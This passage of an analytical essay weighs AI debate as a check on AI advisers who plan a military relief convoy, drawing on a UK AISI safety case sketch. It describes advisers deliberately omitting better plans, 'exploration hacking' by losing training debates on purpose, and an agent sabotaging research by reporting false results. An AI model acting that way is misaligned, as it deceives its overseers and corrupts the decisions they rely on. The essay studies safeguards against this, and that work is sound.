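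Six plans are also twice as many as Adviser One offered, and a tired commander may not read the last three carefully. A staff officer can use the Army's five screening questions to rule out waiting immediately, and can summarize each of the weaker plans in one line, but should not drop a plan just because it is unfamiliar. Neither adviser should do this screening, because whichever one did would have a second chance to omit the corridor.

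### False balance and unearned confidence

A debate can make a bad plan look respectable by giving it as much space as a good one. If Adviser Two's best plan is to land flying boats on a river that is too shallow for them, it still has a reason to argue for that plan, because it would gain nothing by conceding. The commander doesn't have to give both plans equal time and can reject the flying boats as soon as a measurement shows that the river is too shallow.

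A small penalty for plans that fail such checks would give a weak adviser a reason to concede. An adviser that gains 10 from winning and loses 2 if its plan fails should concede unless it has at least a one-in-six chance of winning. But the penalty has to stay small. Adviser One gains only 3 from the corridor, so under the same penalty it would nominate the corridor only if it thought the chance of success was at least 40%.

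Hearing both sides can also make a commander too confident. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, people judged their own reliability more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but they knew they had only two answers to consider. A commander doesn't know whether the options presented are the only ones worth considering, and two advisers who share a blind spot can argue well about the airlift and the road convoy while both overlook the corridor.

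The commander could write down two probabilities before signing the order, one that the chosen plan is the best on the list and one that the list contains the best feasible plan. A good argument between the advisers should raise only the first. The second depends on how the staff searched for plans, including who drafted plans separately, what files they had and whether anyone knew about options outside their own branch.

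### Facts that only one adviser may see

Military secrecy creates a problem that most debate experiments don't have. An adviser on a less secure network may not be allowed to read the report on the enemy's air defences, so it can't check a rival's claim about them. A rival that refuses to explain why it left out an airlift may also have a legitimate reason, so the commander can no longer treat silence as a sign that an adviser is hiding something.

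AI makes this somewhat easier, because the staff can run a copy of Adviser Two on the secure network. The copy can read the report, argue in front of the commander and stay there afterwards, so nothing it has read returns to the less secure system. DIU and Scale AI told Breaking Defense that Thunderforge would handle classified information at multiple levels, so at least one planning system is meant to work on secure networks. If the copy can't have access to the report either, a cleared officer can check it and tell both advisers only what it implies, such as that aircraft can't land before Thursday. Adviser Two would then have to rely on the officer's reading and couldn't spot a mistake in it.

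### Orders that nobody can take back

The most detailed account of when to rely on debate is the safety case sketch that Buhl and colleagues wrote at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

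1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share doesn't grow much once the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim could fail in a way much like omitting an option. During training, a system might avoid some winning arguments to keep people from learning about them or to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. Adviser One could deliberately lose practice debates by never mentioning negotiation, and its trainers might conclude that it had no better plan. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out, though Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches, such as training the opponent further to see whether it can start to win.

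The second claim requires debate to reach nearly the same answers as a full check of every argument, and human judges to be free of serious systematic error. Continued training during use is meant to support the third. For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues confine the agent to a data centre with no outside connection and regularly reset it. Their condition for a low-stakes setting is roughly that

$$\rho k \ll V$$

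where *ρ* is the most that one bad decision can lose, *k* is the number of decisions before the next retraining, and *V* is the total value at stake. A single research mistake usually costs the company little. For the town, one wrong order can lose nearly everything, so *ρ* is close to *V* and the condition fails even when *k* is 1.

A low error rate offers little reassurance in such a case, because retraining the adviser afterwards doesn't recover the trucks. If an adviser is wrong 1% of the time and a commander issues 100 irreversible orders on its advice, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, assuming the errors are independent.

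Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings. They tentatively suggest debating many candidate actions before taking any, which might repair the third claim but only part of the fourth. For the commander, this would work only if the corridor was among the candidates.

The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements, but choosing a relief plan means deciding how much risk to the drivers is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues warn that debating whether a research paper contains false claims might miss claims that are true but misleading, or a poor framing of the problem. A one-sided list of three convoy plans would be hard to catch for the same reason if each plan were described honestly.

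For irreversible orders, debate can supply objections and alternatives, but winning a debate isn't enough reason to trust a plan. The commander can sometimes make the order less final. The staff could contact the six local leaders while the trucks are loading, and send the convoy if any of them refuses. It could also send a few trucks through the corridor before committing the rest. This isn't possible for every order; a strike on a target, for example, can't be tried in stages.

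### Two cheaper checks

Two checks may give the commander much of the benefit without any debate. The commander can announce a minimum standard before seeing any plans, and can ask a second planner, human or AI, for a separate list of plans without showing them the first.

| | Minimum standard | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reveal | Plans that Adviser One knows about but would rather not offer | Plans that Adviser One doesn't know about or has hidden |
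| What the commander needs | A fair idea of what is achievable, and the resolve to refuse | A planner with different blind spots |
| Extra work | Almost none, unless every plan fails | One more list to read |
| Main way it fails | Adviser One knows of nothing good enough, or exaggerates | The second planner misses or hides the same plan |

With a standard of 70, Adviser One has to offer the corridor if it knows the corridor exists, as the theory of delegated choice predicts. But the adviser might also claim that the road convoy is worth 75. The commander can make this harder by setting the standard as something anyone can count, such as tonnes of food delivered by Friday.

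The second planner doesn't need to estimate what is achievable or be good at arguing. A liaison officer with a blank sheet of paper may be a better choice than a powerful AI system that has read the same logistics files as Adviser One.

The two checks work better together because they address different causes of omission, but a second planner adds little if it shares Adviser One's blind spots.

The commander should therefore start with both checks, which take well under an hour, and add the argument when the lists differ on something important. If only the second planner's list includes the corridor, and the commander can't tell whether it is better than the airlift, questioning two opposed advisers is probably worth the extra hours. If both lists put the corridor first, the commander would do better to spend those hours contacting the six local leaders.
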